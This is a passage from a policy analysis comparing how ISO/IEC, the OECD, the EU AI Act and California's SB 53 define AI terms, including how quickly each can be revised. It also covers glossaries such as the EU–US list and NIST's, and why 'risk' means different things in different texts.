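If a harmonised standard and the Act conflict, the Act prevails. Following the standard only creates a presumption that a product complies with the law, which an authority can rebut with evidence that it doesn't. Providers of general-purpose models can't yet rely on this presumption because, according to the JRC, the Commission's request for standards leaves out their duties. They have to work from the Act, the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice.

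### How quickly each text can change

Finding the current version takes more effort when several bodies revise their texts on different schedules.

| Text | Who can change it | Latest or next step | Time involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | National standards bodies, by vote | Amendment on generative AI; European adoption planned for March 2027 | Nearly three and a half years from registration |
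| OECD definition of "AI system" | OECD Council | Revised in November 2023 | Four and a half years after the original |
| AI Act, definitions | European Parliament and Council | "Safety component" redefined in July 2026 | Under eight months from the Commission's proposal |
| AI Act, 10²⁵ threshold | European Commission | Unchanged in July 2026 | No fixed schedule |
| SB 53, definitions | California's legislature | First official recommendations due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly review, then a bill |

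ISO/IEC registered the first amendment to its AI vocabulary on 27 October 2023 and began a committee ballot on it a year later, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*. Voting on the next draft closed in November 2025. In June 2026, ISO (2022) still listed the amendment as in development.

The ISO/IEC (2025) draft defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". A weather model such as Aurora could qualify, as it does in researchers' usage. The draft defines an AI model only as a model used in an AI system, which doesn't clarify where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. It has no entry for "general-purpose AI model" or "frontier model", so a company can't use it to define either legal term.

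Two other changes to the vocabulary are easy to overestimate. ISO lists the December 2025 correction under the French version, and the English text that SIST reissued still refers to "human-defined objectives". ISO/IEC has also begun a second amendment. The entry in DIN's *Information technology* gives a starting date of 26 October 2025 but no subject.

The Commission can move faster because Article 51 of the Act empowers it to change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This power is meant to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Only the legislators can rewrite the definition of "systemic risk".

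California's Department of Technology has less authority. It recommends changes to "frontier model" and the related terms, and the legislature decides. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendations. Replacing the threshold altogether, as some current proposals would, requires the same process.

The OECD updated its wording within about a year of ChatGPT's release, which is quick for an international body, but each legislature then had to decide whether to adopt the new wording.

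#### Does the delay matter?

If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fortyfold between the registration of ISO's amendment and its planned European adoption. A compute threshold that took as long to revise would be out of date before the revision was finished.

Definitions in words go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. "A wide range of tasks" means much the same as it did in 2021, and "capabilities that match the most advanced models" stays current because the comparison changes as models improve. ISO's slowness causes problems mainly because legislators and regulators write their own definitions while they wait, and those definitions then have to be reconciled. Compute thresholds need a faster updating process than vocabulary does, and the EU is better placed than California to provide one, if the Commission uses its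 power to amend them.

Faster standards could also mean less scrutiny. The JRC attributes much of the delay to the difficulty of agreeing on each document's content and scope. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more of a voice. Seven weeks later, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters for definitions too, because a choice such as removing property damage from "harm" can change what companies check for, and few people outside the committee will have seen the argument for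 it.

### Shared glossaries and useful differences

Officials have also tried to agree on terms before those terms appear in law. In May 2023 the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, published a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions and notes on how each side understood them. A second edition followed in April 2024. The list settled some wording among the people who wrote it, but it was not binding.

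Drafters of binding texts show little sign of using the list. The AI Act follows the OECD's definition of "AI system", and California and New York adapted similar wording for "AI model". The draft European risk standard cites the Act or ISO and IEC documents for "AI system", "provider", "risk" and "harm". Officials may still find the list helpful in negotiations, where its use would leave less of a record.

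In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a glossary of trustworthy AI that collects several existing definitions for many terms and names the source of each. It does not resolve disagreements between the definitions, but it helps a reader who needs to know which meaning a document uses. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework gives "risk" another meaning, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, good or bad.

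The EU's railway agency, ERA, labels definitions in a similar way. Its *Risk* entry gives ISO's wording, the document it comes from and the context in which it applies, and the agency keeps other definitions of the word alongside it. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a plan by CEN and CENELEC for an overview of key terms across the AI Act standards. The planned overview will have no legal effect either, but it is more likely to be read than the EU–US list because companies that use the standards will need to know how their terms relate to each other.

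These labelled collections assume that some differences should stay, which seems right for "risk". A hospital deciding whether to buy diagnostic software needs to consider the patients it would fail to help without it, and ISO's definition can include those missed benefits. A regulator checking the same software needs to know whom it could injure. If the Act adopted ISO's wording, a provider could offset injuries to a few patients with faster diagnosis for most and call the total risk low. Managers would lose a common term for gains and losses if ISO's management standards adopted the Act's wording.

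If a company keeps both meanings of "risk", its staff have to run two assessments and remember which is which. This burdens a small company more than a large one. Using the terms "risk to the company" and "risk to people" would remove some of the confusion.

Other differences serve no obvious purpose, such as ISO's narrow sense of "autonomous" or the US states' decision to count integer operations when the EU does not. Legislators can remove differences between their laws when their aims are similar enough, as New York's did by adopting California's test for a large developer.
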